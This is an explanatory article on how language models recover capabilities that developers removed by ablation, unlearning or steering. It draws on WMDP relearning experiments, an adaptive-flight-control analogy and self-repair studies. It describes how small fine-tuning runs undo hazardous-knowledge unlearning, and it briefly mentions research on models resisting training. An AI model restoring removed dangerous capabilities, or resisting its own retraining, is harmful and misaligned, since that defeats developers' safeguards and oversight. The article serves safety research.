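# How Neural Networks Compensate for Ablation, Unlearning and Capability Removal

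## Safety interventions on a trained network and the ways it can recover

A neural network compensates when it regains some or all of an ability that someone deliberately disabled. This matters for AI safety because developers try to make models safer by switching off internal parts, erasing knowledge or editing behaviour, and a model that recovers may become dangerous again after it has passed its tests.

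Recovery can take very little training, as an experiment from November 2026 shows. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) trained Zephyr-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to fail a four-choice test on hazardous biology. The treated model scored about 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then trained it further on 60 samples of the text it was supposed to have unlearned, and its score rose to about 63%. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had measured the original model's score at 65.5% in *The WMDP Benchmark*.

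Sixty samples are unlikely to contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge had presumably never been removed. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* by training on some of the questions and testing on others. A treated Llama model with eight billion parameters went from 25.9% to 63.4% in 30 training steps of six examples each. The untreated model started at 48.2% and reached about the same score in 20 steps, so the treatment added about ten steps for an attacker. Because the untreated model also improved, part of the treated model's rise was ordinary learning, perhaps of the question format or of related facts.

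Both experiments use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues built to measure hazardous knowledge and test methods of erasing it. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, lists 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry in the version now in use. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to weapon-making, borders on it or forms a component of it, but not weapon-making itself, so that publishing them would not arm anyone. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. The 60-sample experiment gives reason to doubt that a low score means the knowledge is missing.

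### How a transformer computes and learns

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, the residual stream. The stream passes through a stack of layers, and each layer holds several attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, whereas the MLP works on the current position alone, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out. Both add their results to the stream. If $h$ is the stream as it enters a layer, then

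$$h' = h + \text{(sum of attention head outputs)}, \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h').$$

Researchers call a small set of connected components that produces a given behaviour a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that, because components' outputs are added together, each one can influence any component downstream, including those many layers later. Disabling one component therefore changes the input to everything after it, and those later components may compute something different.

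After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one number, called a logit, for each possible next token. On WMDP, Li and colleagues count whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest logit as the model's answer. A slight change near the output can therefore make the score collapse. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens in practice while the internal features remain intact.

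A network's weights, written $\theta$, are the adjustable numbers that fix what each component computes. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, which for a language model measures how improbable the model finds the actual next token $x_t$ given the tokens before it:

$$\mathcal{L}(x;\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, using a smaller, chosen set of texts. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for download. Companies that keep their weights private may still sell fine-tuning as a service, so a customer's data can change those models too.

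In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Developers have no index of where a model stores its knowledge of hazardous biology.

### The interventions

**Ablation** replaces a component's output during a run with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, without changing the network's weights. Researchers mostly use ablation to find out what a component does. If ablating an attention head lowers the logit of the correct answer, that head presumably contributed to it. As a safety measure, a developer would ablate the component responsible for the unwanted behavior on every run.

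**Projecting out a direction** targets a concept that may not have its own component. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the residual stream, and a common way to estimate one is to subtract the average stream vector on one kind of prompt from the average on another. If $r$ is a unit vector in that direction, the intervention replaces the stream vector $h$ with $h - (r \cdot h)\,r$. This removes everything along $r$, but a second copy of the concept in another direction would remain. A developer can make the change permanent by applying the same projection to every matrix that writes into the stream.

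**Steering** instead adds a vector $v$, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a related method that redirects activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs) away from hazardous content. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 43.1% to 26.5%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional subjects, fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. The method takes little compute because it changes no weights, but for the same reason anyone who holds the weights can run the model without it.

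**Unlearning** is further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest. It needs a forget set $D_f$, the data whose influence should go, and a retain set $D_r$, the data on which performance should hold. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the usual objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta \mid D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta \mid D_r),$$

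where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the retained material gets. Methods differ mainly in the forget term $\ell_f$. Gradient ascent maximises the ordinary next-token loss on the forget set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the method in the Zephyr experiment, treats the forget texts as answers to avoid and minimises a loss that penalises the model for still favouring them. RMU, which Li and colleagues presented alongside WMDP under the name CUT, trains the activations at a chosen layer to move to a displaced target on hazardous text and to stay where they were on harmless text.

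In the CUT version the displacement comes from a pair of prompts, one telling the model that it is a novice at, say, bioterrorism and the other that it is an expert. The difference between the resulting activations gives a vector $v$, and the loss is

$$\|M(x_f) - (M_0(x_f) + c\,v)\|^2 + \alpha\,\|M(x_r) - M_0(x_r)\|^2,$$

with $M$ the activations of the model in training, $M_0$ those of the frozen original, $x_f$ and $x_r$ texts from the two sets, and $c$ and $\alpha$ constants. Zephyr-7B fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and lost 1.5 points on MMLU, although its knowledge of ordinary virology and computer security suffered badly. Li and colleagues found it enough to update three layers. The rest of the network, with whatever it held about biology, stayed exactly as it was.

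WMDP concerns a whole field of knowledge that a model has learned from many sources. Privacy law raises the narrower problem of removing the influence of particular records. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 200 fictional authors invented by GPT-4, each with 20 questions and answers. An experimenter fine-tunes a model on all of them and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the facts occur nowhere else, the experimenter can also train a model without those authors and compare the two. WMDP has no such reference model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, use "unlearning" only for removing a concept or capability and call the TOFU problem "untraining". They expect untraining to need smaller changes to the weights in some cases, so a method's success on TOFU is weak evidence of how well it would remove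 knowledge of hazardous biology.

**Fact editing** changes a single association, such as the city in which a landmark stands. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced two widely used methods, ROME and MEMIT, in 2022. ROME treats a matrix inside an MLP as a lookup table that maps a pattern representing the subject to one representing what the model associates with it. It computes a small change to that matrix so that the subject retrieves a new answer. MEMIT spreads such changes over several layers to edit many facts at once.

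**Filtering of training data** removes hazardous documents from the corpus before training, so the network never learns from them. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position*, a paper on the control of capabilities, that the filter has to catch nearly every document that contributes to the capability, and that a model may still work out harmful information from harmless text. If the unwanted capability appears anyway, the developer has to pay to train the model again.

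### Suppression and removal

Any of these interventions can produce a low test score, but the score alone does not show whether the capability was suppressed or removed. A suppressed capability no longer shows in the network's behavior, though its machinery stays in the weights. Removal means that nothing is left from which the capability could easily be restored. Siddiqui and colleagues class refusal training and learning from human preferences as mostly suppression. Unlearning is meant to remove capabilities, but they cite growing evidence that it also leaves traces.

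Li and colleagues had reason to think that their method, RMU, did more than hide the knowledge. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the right answers off the unlearned model's activations, and the probes did barely better than chance. An automated search for prompts that would extract an answer still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, though it had succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50. Yet the Llama model that recovered in 30 training steps had undergone RMU. Gradient descent can evidently restore knowledge quickly even when probes and prompts fail to find it. Ataee and Triantafillou also cite work in which storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which teaches the network nothing, brought unlearned knowledge back.

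A model trained on filtered data showed the opposite pattern. Rosati and colleagues tested one from O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the main study of filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models. It initially scored 40.8% on the biology questions, compared with 25.9% for the RMU model, so it looked more dangerous. But after 510 steps at the learning rate (the size of each weight change) that had restored the RMU model in 30, it had reached only 47.6%. At three times that rate, it passed 60% in about 126 steps. The comparison is rough because the two models have different origins, but it suggests that the amount of training needed to restore a capability is a better guide to whether it was removed than the model's score before retraining.

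Forgetting can be permanent without being targeted. Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if a brief round of training returns performance to about its original level, and irreversible if performance stays low. In one of their harsher runs, 100 successive requests to unlearn by gradient ascent reduced a model's accuracy on the forget set to zero, and retraining recovered only 2%. But accuracy on the retain set had also fallen to zero, so the run had damaged the model as a whole. Xu and colleagues therefore count forgetting as targeted erasure only if the lasting damage stays within the forget set.

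### Three settings for recovery

A network can recover within a single run, with its weights fixed. When a researcher ablates an attention head, later components receive an altered residual stream, and some of them contribute more to the right answer as a result, which is called self-repair. These components adapt only in the sense that their output depends on their input. The network stores no change, so the effect disappears once the head is restored.

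Recovery can also happen across the text that a model generates or reads. A language model produces one token at a time and takes each new token as input for the next, so a steered model that has started a sentence badly may go on to correct it. A user can also paste in a chapter on the subject that a developer unlearned, and the model may use it to answer. In both cases the weights stay fixed, and the model adapts by processing its context, which carries information from one step to the next.

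The third setting is further training, where an optimiser changes the weights and somebody has to run it. Fan and colleagues write relearning as the search for a change $\delta$ to the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ that minimises a loss on a small part of the forget set:

$$\min_\delta \; \ell_{\text{relearn}}(\theta_u + \delta \mid D_f').$$

The person fine-tuning the model may be an attacker who has downloaded the weights, or a customer with harmless data and no interest in biology. Ataee and Triantafillou list studies in which training on benign data, or on the retain set itself, was enough to restore capabilities a model had lost. These changes to the weights last, and whoever holds the weights can copy and share them.

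Researchers often say that a network "routes around" an intervention, but the phrase doesn't imply intention. Gradient descent changes whichever weights reduce the loss, and if the old mechanism is still intact, reconnecting it usually takes less training than building a new one. As in a machine with a failed part, recovery depends on spare components, an error signal, adjustable settings, enough influence over the output, and enough time. A model would be resisting deliberately if it acted to keep training from changing it. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) investigates this possibility in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own outputs.

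## How an adaptive controller compensates for a failed actuator

Control engineers have long studied how an aircraft can keep flying after its rudder jams or part of its elevator stops responding. For machines with simple enough dynamics, they can prove when the remaining parts will compensate for the lost one and when compensation is impossible. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large neural network, but the engineering research identifies the separate things compensation requires and quantifies its drawbacks.

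Engineers call the machine being controlled the plant. Its state $x$ describes its condition at a given moment, such as an aircraft's speed and pitch. An actuator is a device the controller uses to act on the plant, such as the motor that moves a rudder. The controller reads the state and sends each actuator a command $v$. A healthy actuator delivers an input $u$ equal to its command, but a stuck one delivers a constant input whatever the command.

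In model reference adaptive control, the engineer also writes down a reference model, a small simulated system that responds to instructions the way the plant should. The tracking error is the gap between the plant's state and the reference model's, $e = x - x_m$. The controller multiplies its measurements by adjustable numbers called gains to compute its command. An adaptive law uses the tracking error to adjust the gains while the machine runs.

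A 2004 monograph by Tao, Shuhao Chen, Xidong Tang and Suresh Joshi sets out the method for stuck actuators, and Tao and Joshi's *Direct Adaptive Control of Systems with Actuator Failures* gives a compact overview. An actuator may stick at any moment and in any position, and the controller gets no signal showing which one has failed. Direct adaptive control changes the gains from the error alone, without first diagnosing the fault and then switching to a controller that suits it, as many other designs do.

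### A plant with two actuators

Take a plant whose state is a single number, with two identical actuators:

$$\dot x = x + u_1 + u_2,$$

where $\dot x$ is the rate at which $x$ changes. Without control, any departure from zero grows. Both actuators receive the same command $v$, an arrangement that Tao and Joshi recommend for identical parts such as the segments of one rudder. The reference model is

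$$\dot x_m = -2x_m + 2r,$$

where $r$ is the instruction, such as a speed that the pilot has selected. If $r$ stays constant, $x_m$ settles at $r$.

While both actuators work, the plant obeys $\dot x = x + 2v$. The command $v = -1.5x + r$ turns this into $\dot x = -2x + 2r$, which is exactly the reference model. Now suppose that actuator 2 sticks at 0.4. The plant becomes

$$\dot x = x + v + 0.4,$$

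so the command has half its former effect and a constant push disturbs the state. If the controller kept its old gains, then at $r = 0.5$ the state would drift from 0.5 to 1.8. The command that restores the reference model is

$$v = -3x + 2r - 0.4.$$

The gains on $x$ and $r$ have doubled to make up for the stuck actuator, and the constant term cancels that actuator's push.

An adaptive controller uses a command of the same shape with adjustable gains, $v = kx + lr + c$, and changes them by

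$$\dot k = -\gamma e x, \qquad \dot l = -\gamma e r, \qquad \dot c = -\gamma e,$$

where the positive constant $\gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation. If $x$ is positive and above its target, $e$ is positive, so $k$ and $c$ fall and the command falls with them. Neither the number 0.4 nor the identity of the stuck actuator appears in these equations. The engineer does have to know one thing in advance, which is that a higher command pushes $x$ up and not down.

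### Why the error goes to zero

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that measures how far a system is from where it should be and that never increases as the system runs. Let $b$ be the number of working actuators, and let $\tilde k$, $\tilde l$ and $\tilde c$ be the gaps between the current gains and the ones that would reproduce the reference model. Subtracting the reference model from the plant gives

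$$\dot e = -2e + b\,(\tilde k x + \tilde l r + \tilde c).$$

The error would die away by itself if the gains were right, and wrong gains feed it. Now define

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + \tfrac{b}{2\gamma}\left(\tilde k^2 + \tilde l^2 + \tilde c^2\right).$$

Its rate of change has one part from the error and one from the gains. The error contributes $-2e^2 + b\,e(\tilde k x + \tilde l r + \tilde c)$. Under the adaptive law, the gains contribute $-b\,e(\tilde k x + \tilde l r + \tilde c)$, which cancels everything except

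$$\dot V = -2e^2.$$

$V$ therefore never increases, so the error and the gains stay bounded. Since $V$ cannot drop below zero, the total of $e^2$ over all future time must be finite. The error also changes at a limited rate, and together these two conditions imply that it approaches zero.

When the actuator fails, the gains that would reproduce the reference model change abruptly, so $V$ jumps. If the controller had exactly the right gains beforehand, the gaps become 1.5, −1 and 0.4, and $V$ rises from zero to about $1.7/\gamma$. After that it falls again. Tao and Joshi's proof for plants with many states follows the same steps and allows for any finite number of failures, provided each one leaves enough working actuators.

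### Recovery without a diagnosis

The proof guarantees that the error will vanish, but not that the gains will reach −3, 2 and −0.4. Suppose the plant was running steadily at $r = 0.5$ when the actuator stuck, and the instruction does not change. The state can stay at 0.5 as long as the command equals −0.9, and many combinations of gains give that value. Solving the equations gives final gains of about $k = -1.87$, $l = 0.81$ and $c = -0.37$, whatever the value of $\gamma$. The gain on $r$ started at 1 and moved away from 2.

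If someone froze those gains and changed the instruction to $r = -1$, the state would settle at −0.91 and get there less than half as fast as the reference model. If adaptation were still running, the new error would change the gains again. A constant instruction doesn't vary enough to force the gains to their correct values. Engineers call an input that does "persistently exciting".

So a controller can restore the behaviour its instructions call for without identifying the fault, even implicitly. Tao and Joshi point out that when each actuator has its own command, spare actuators leave the controller with more gains than it needs, so several correct sets of gains produce identical behaviour.

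### What compensation uses up

At $r = 0.5$, $x$ settles at 0.5 both before and after the failure, but the command needed to hold it there changes from −0.25 to −0.9. Because feedback compensates for the fault, measuring only $x$ would not reveal it.

Real actuators have limits, so suppose these accept only commands between −1 and 1. When both work, a steady state requires $x = -2v$, so the plant can hold any target between −2 and 2. When one is stuck at 0.4, a steady state requires $x = -v - 0.4$, and the range shrinks to between −1.4 and 0.6. The failure reduces the distance from a target of 0.5 to the upper end of the range from 1.5 to 0.1.

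This plant cannot recover once $x$ exceeds 0.6, because even the lowest command then gives $\dot x = x - 0.6 > 0$, and $x$ keeps growing. With the old gains, $x$ would pass 0.6 only 0.16 time units after the failure. An adaptive law has to change the command before then, but the proof above does not guarantee this because it assumes that the actuators have no limits. Tao and Joshi list actuator saturation among the problems that still need work.

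Raising $\gamma$ speeds up the response. In the example, it reduces the total squared error after the failure, which is about $0.18/\gamma$ if the actuators have no limits. But it also makes the error oscillate at a higher frequency, roughly proportional to the square root of $\gamma$, and the oscillations die away no sooner. Burken, Nguyen and Griffin describe the same trade-off in flight control, where a large adaptive gain reduces the error quickly but can cause high-frequency oscillations that make the controller less robust.

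If both actuators stick, the command disappears from the equation, leaving $\dot x = x + \text{constant}$. The controller then has no way to influence the plant, so no adaptive law can help, however good its error signal.

### The matching and rank conditions

Most plants have several states and actuators that act on them differently. Tao and Joshi write a linear plant as $\dot x = Ax + Bu$, where $A$ describes how the states influence one another and each column of $B$ gives the direction in which one actuator pushes the state. To describe a failure they use a diagonal matrix $\sigma$, with a 1 for each stuck actuator and a 0 for each working one, and a list $\bar u$ of the positions in which actuators have stuck. The plant then obeys

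$$\dot x = Ax + B(I-\sigma)v + B\sigma\bar u.$$

The middle term is what the controller can still do, and the last is the disturbance from the stuck parts. Their rank condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}[B(I-\sigma)] = \operatorname{rank}[B],$$

which means that the working actuators must still span every direction that the full set could push in. Counting spares is not enough. Take three actuators with

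$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a system has three actuators, and the second can replace the first if the first sticks. If the third sticks, no combination of the two that still work can reproduce its push.

A spare may also be a different kind of part from the one that failed. In July 1989 the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart, and debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The pilots steered the DC-10 by giving its two wing engines unequal thrust and reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, although the aircraft broke up on landing and there were casualties. In *Adaptive Failure Compensation for Aircraft Flight Control Using Engine Differentials*, Liu, Tang and colleagues built a controller that uses engine thrust in this way. In their model of a large transport aircraft, a suitable mix of unequal thrust and aileron movement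 has exactly the same effect as the rudder, so the rank condition still holds when the rudder sticks. Flight control models usually treat the engines as one, which leaves out this spare capacity.

The matching condition concerns the target. For a reference model $\dot x_m = A_m x_m + B_m r$, there must be gains $K_\sigma$, $L_\sigma$ and $c_\sigma$ that satisfy

$$A + B(I-\sigma)K_\sigma = A_m, \qquad B(I-\sigma)L_\sigma = B_m, \qquad B(I-\sigma)c_\sigma = -B\sigma\bar u.$$

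In the example with one stuck actuator, these equations become $1 - 3 = -2$, $2 = 2$ and $-0.4 = -0.4$. The engineer needs to know that such gains exist but not their values. The rank condition guarantees that the last equation has a solution, because the working actuators can then push in any direction the stuck ones do. The other two equations also depend on the reference model, so a poor choice of model can make exact compensation impossible even with many spare actuators.

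The adaptive law for the general case has the same form as before. For the gains on the state it is

$$\dot K = -S^\top B_m^\top P\, e\, x^\top,$$

the error multiplied by the measured state, with fixed matrices that convert an error in the state into corrections to the commands. The matrix $S$ carries the prior knowledge that the example needed about the direction of the actuators' effect.

Protecting against more failures places stricter conditions on the actuators. Five actuators can fail in 30 combinations if at least one survives. To guarantee exact tracking of every state after any four fail, all five must push in the same direction, since any one of them may have to control the plant alone. Tao and Joshi acknowledge that matching every state is often unrealistic for aircraft, whose dynamics are known only roughly. Tracking a few chosen outputs requires weaker conditions, but the remaining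 actuators must then be coordinated to keep the plant stable.

Redundant actuators can push against each other even when they are healthy. In *Adaptive Control Allocation in the Presence of Actuator Failures*, Liu and Crespo compute one command for a whole group of actuators and adapt the share that each one receives. They keep all the shares positive so that identical surfaces don't move in opposite directions and cancel each other's effects.

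### Stuck control surfaces in simulation and in flight

Liu and Crespo tested their method on a linear model of NASA's Generic Transport Model, an aircraft whose elevator has four segments with identical effects. The aircraft was supposed to gain 10 feet per second of airspeed, but one segment stuck at 10 degrees after one second. The controller kept the aircraft stable, and the tracking error approached zero. According to the model's equations, holding the new speed takes about 0.7 degrees from each segment when all four work. With one stuck at 10 degrees, the other three have to deflect in the opposite direction, averaging about −2.4 degrees.

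A controller can also recover from a failure that has gone uncorrected for some time. In one of Liu and Tang's simulations, an aircraft similar to a Boeing 747 was flying at 774 feet per second and 40,000 feet when its rudder stuck 10 seconds into the run. With a fixed controller, the yaw angle never settled back to zero. When Liu and Tang switched adaptation on at 60 seconds, all the states eventually returned to steady flight. Recovery was possible because the remaining controls could still correct the aircraft's motion after the 50-second delay.

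Both studies used linear models, but *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (Demir, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) simulated a fighter with seven control surfaces and nonlinear dynamics. The controller contains an explicit model of what each surface does, and it updates that model whenever the difference between predicted and measured accelerations crosses a threshold. The rudder stuck at 1.5 seconds, which triggered an update. After a short transient, the aircraft followed commands again, relying more on the healthy surfaces.

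Flight tests gave less clear-cut results. From early 2006, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a frozen left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's control in pitch and roll. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports tests with the surface frozen at its normal position for steady flight and at 2 and 4 degrees from it. With one stabilator frozen, a pitch command produced half the expected pitching moment and a significant roll. The adaptive part of the controller was a small neural network that computed a weighted sum of inputs for each axis and changed the weights whenever the error exceeded a threshold.

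Once the remaining surfaces had rebalanced the aircraft, it responded to small manoeuvres in essentially the same way for all three frozen positions. But the larger offsets left the working surfaces closer to their limits, so a full-stick roll was more likely to reach those limits. This is the same loss of margin as in the two-actuator example, and small manoeuvres would not have revealed it.

Adaptation generally improved the pitch response but made the aircraft prone to roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's movements fall out of step. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues report pilots' ratings for precise formation flying (1 is best, 10 is worst). With the failure, the average rating was 4 without adaptation and 5 with it. One pilot's rating went from 4 to 7. There are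 too few ratings to determine how much worse the handling became, but the adaptive system clearly did not make it good again.

Burken and colleagues traced the trouble to the way the system used its error signal. Signals between the neural network and the flight computer arrived 50 to 60 milliseconds late, which produced errors that no change of weights could remove. One of the network's inputs came from the same error that drove its learning, so the corresponding weight kept growing in one direction until the aircraft oscillated, and the oscillation produced more error. The engineers had also set the thresholds at 120% of the errors seen in a healthy aircraft. For roll, these were so high that most of the adaptation took place in the first two seconds after the failure. A redesign removed the input derived from the error and simplified the thresholds. In later flights, it performed significantly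 better than both the first version and the controller without adaptation.

### Four conditions, and what they mean for a network

In all these cases, compensation depended on other parts that could do the lost job, an error signal that showed the loss, settings that could change in response, and enough control authority and time. The table gives the language-model equivalent of each condition, separately for fine-tuning and for a single run with fixed weights.

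| Condition | Two-actuator plant | Fine-tuning | Single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare parts | Actuator 1 pushes in the same direction as actuator 2 | Surviving machinery, and weights that training can put to new use | Later components that can supply some of the missing output |
| Error signal | $e = x - x_m$ | The loss on the training texts | None, only an altered residual stream |
| Adjustable settings | $k$, $l$ and $c$ | The weights that the optimiser updates | None |
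| Authority and time | Commands between −1 and 1, changed before $x$ passes 0.6 | Training steps, data and learning rate | The layers that remain after the ablation |

Fine-tuning has a close formal resemblance to an adaptive law. Let $h$ be the vector that a transformer's final matrix $W$ converts into logits. Let $p$ be the list of probabilities that the model gives to the possible next tokens, and $y$ a list with a 1 for the actual next token and 0 elsewhere. One step of gradient descent on the next-token loss changes the matrix by

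$$\Delta W = -\eta\,(p - y)\,h^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Like the adaptive law for $K$, this multiplies an error by the input that the weights act on. For earlier layers, the training procedure first calculates how much each one contributed to the error. Some flight controllers use a gradient rule too. In F/A-18 tests by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, the simplest design had one adaptive parameter each for pitch and roll, with a basic gradient-based update.

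The resemblance explains why someone can restore an unlearned capability without knowing how the developer suppressed it. The loss on a few relevant texts serves as the tracking error, and gradient descent changes whichever weights reduce it. The recovery may also be incomplete, as it was when the gains settled at −1.87, 0.81 and −0.37. A model may answer the questions it was retrained on using a different mechanism from the original, one that fails on other questions.

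A controller can also compensate when only a few of its settings can adapt. In another simulation, Liu and Crespo cut an aileron's effectiveness to 20% and froze the main controller. Only two numbers could still adapt, the shares of the command sent to the aileron and to the rudder. The aircraft still recovered, with a slightly worse transient. Freezing most of a network's weights may likewise fail to prevent relearning if the remaining weights have enough influence over the output.

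A single run of the network has no adaptive law, because no weight changes in response to an error. Self-repair is closer to the fault tolerance built into a fixed controller. In the two-actuator plant, the fixed command $v = -10.5x + 10r$ also makes a healthy plant settle at $r$. When actuator 2 sticks at 0.4 and $r = 0.5$, the state settles at 0.57, compared with 1.8 under the weaker fixed command. The stronger feedback offsets most of the fault's effect without any change in gain.

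Even this comparison overstates the network's ability to correct itself. The controller measures the result of its command and adjusts the command, whereas information in a transformer moves only forward through the layers while it computes a token. A later component can respond to an altered residual stream, but it receives no measurement of the final output. Text generation does create feedback, since each token becomes input for computing the next, but the weights stay fixed.

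### Where the comparison is loose

The Lyapunov argument worked because the gaps in the gains entered the error equation linearly, so one simple function could cancel their effect. In a deep network, the effect of a weight in one layer depends on the weights in all the others. Experiments show that fine-tuning often restores a lost capability, but no known function guarantees that it will. Even control theory has only partial results for nonlinear plants, and the F-15 shows that an adaptive system with a proof of bounded error can still handle badly in flight.

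Fine-tuning has no fixed counterpart to the reference model either. Everyone involved wants a damaged aircraft to fly like a healthy one, and engineers build that target into the controller. In fine-tuning, whoever runs the training sets the target by choosing the data. A developer who removes a model's knowledge of hazardous biology and an attacker who restores it minimize different losses. A customer may fine-tune the model for a purpose unrelated to biology, and then the loss contains no direct signal that the knowledge is missing. If the capability returns anyway, it is a side effect of changes to weights that serve several purposes, which the theory of stuck actuators does not cover.

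An adaptive controller cannot free a stuck actuator, such as a jammed rudder, by changing its gains. Unlearning, however, changes weights that further training can change back, so fine-tuning can repair the damaged part as well as work around it. A component that the developer deletes, or holds at zero throughout any later training, would be more like the jammed rudder. But someone who has downloaded the weights can undo that too, by adding new components.

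Under the rank condition, a plant whose working actuators cannot push in a needed direction will never match its reference model, however long it adapts. The condition is less strict for a neural network because retraining can build mechanisms that the network never had, although recovery is then slower and takes more compute. Even the model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data scored above 60% on the biology questions after enough retraining.

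Recovery alone is poor evidence that the original mechanism survived. *Experimental Flight Testing of a Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Autopilot for Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (Lee, Spencer and colleagues, 2022) reports that an adaptive autopilot restored normal tracking in a simulation with an aileron stuck at an unknown angle. In another simulation, with the fixed part of the attitude controller turned off, the adaptive part learned the gains it needed from scratch. Someone who saw only the aircraft's final path could not have told whether the adaptive part had supplemented a working fixed controller or replaced a missing one.

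## Compensation within a single run of the network

Every component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can measure what each one contributes to the answer. Comparing these contributions before and after an ablation shows where any recovery comes from.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The first detailed case came from GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how it completes a sentence that introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The answer should be Mary, the name that appears only once. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The average was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

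Three heads near the end of the network are mainly responsible for producing the answer. Wang and colleagues call them name movers because they attend to a name earlier in the sentence (take information from its position) and raise that name's logit. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

To check whether they had missed any name movers, they ablated all three at once by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same structure that contained three unrelated names. The replacement output still indicated that a name should come next, but not which one. The logit difference fell by only 5%, which leaves the odds of the correct name over the other at about 29 to 1.

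Other heads were now writing the name. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the most direct influence and called them backup name movers. Only four closely resembled the original three. Two copied both names equally, one favoured the first mention of John, and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause. Despite these differences, the heads' combined output still favoured Mary.

### The Hydra effect

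That result came from one small model and one kind of sentence. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole attention layer or one MLP at a time, replacing its output with its output on other prompts.

They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's top token, with all other components held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and later components can change in response. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. If later components merely built on the layer's output, ablating the layer would harm them too, and the total effect would be at least as large.

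When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads in place of severed ones. The late MLPs, which lowered the logit of the top token in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

The two responses can produce the same direct and total effects. Suppose an early component writes 2 into the stream. A later backup might add nothing when the 2 is present and add 2 when it is missing, so that the sum is always 2. A later eraser might instead subtract whatever the early component wrote, so that the sum is always 0. The early component has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0 in both networks, but only the network with the backup can still supply the 2 when that component is removed.

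Across all the prompts, McGrath and colleagues fitted a line relating the direct effect that an ablation removed to the change in later components' direct effects. At middle layers, attention layers whose direct effects grew and MLPs whose opposition weakened together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The fit was best at layer 23 of 32, where the line explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response to ablating that layer came from the MLPs, so attention heads taking over the lost function contributed little.

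### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of language. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on general text, using a million tokens for most of their models. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. If an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

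Many late-layer heads in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied enormously between tokens. Ablating the same head could lower the logit by the full direct effect on one token and raise it above its original value on another. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-410M, its direct effects were significant but showed no clear relation to the loss. An average such as 70% is therefore a poor predictor of an ablation's effect on a particular prompt.

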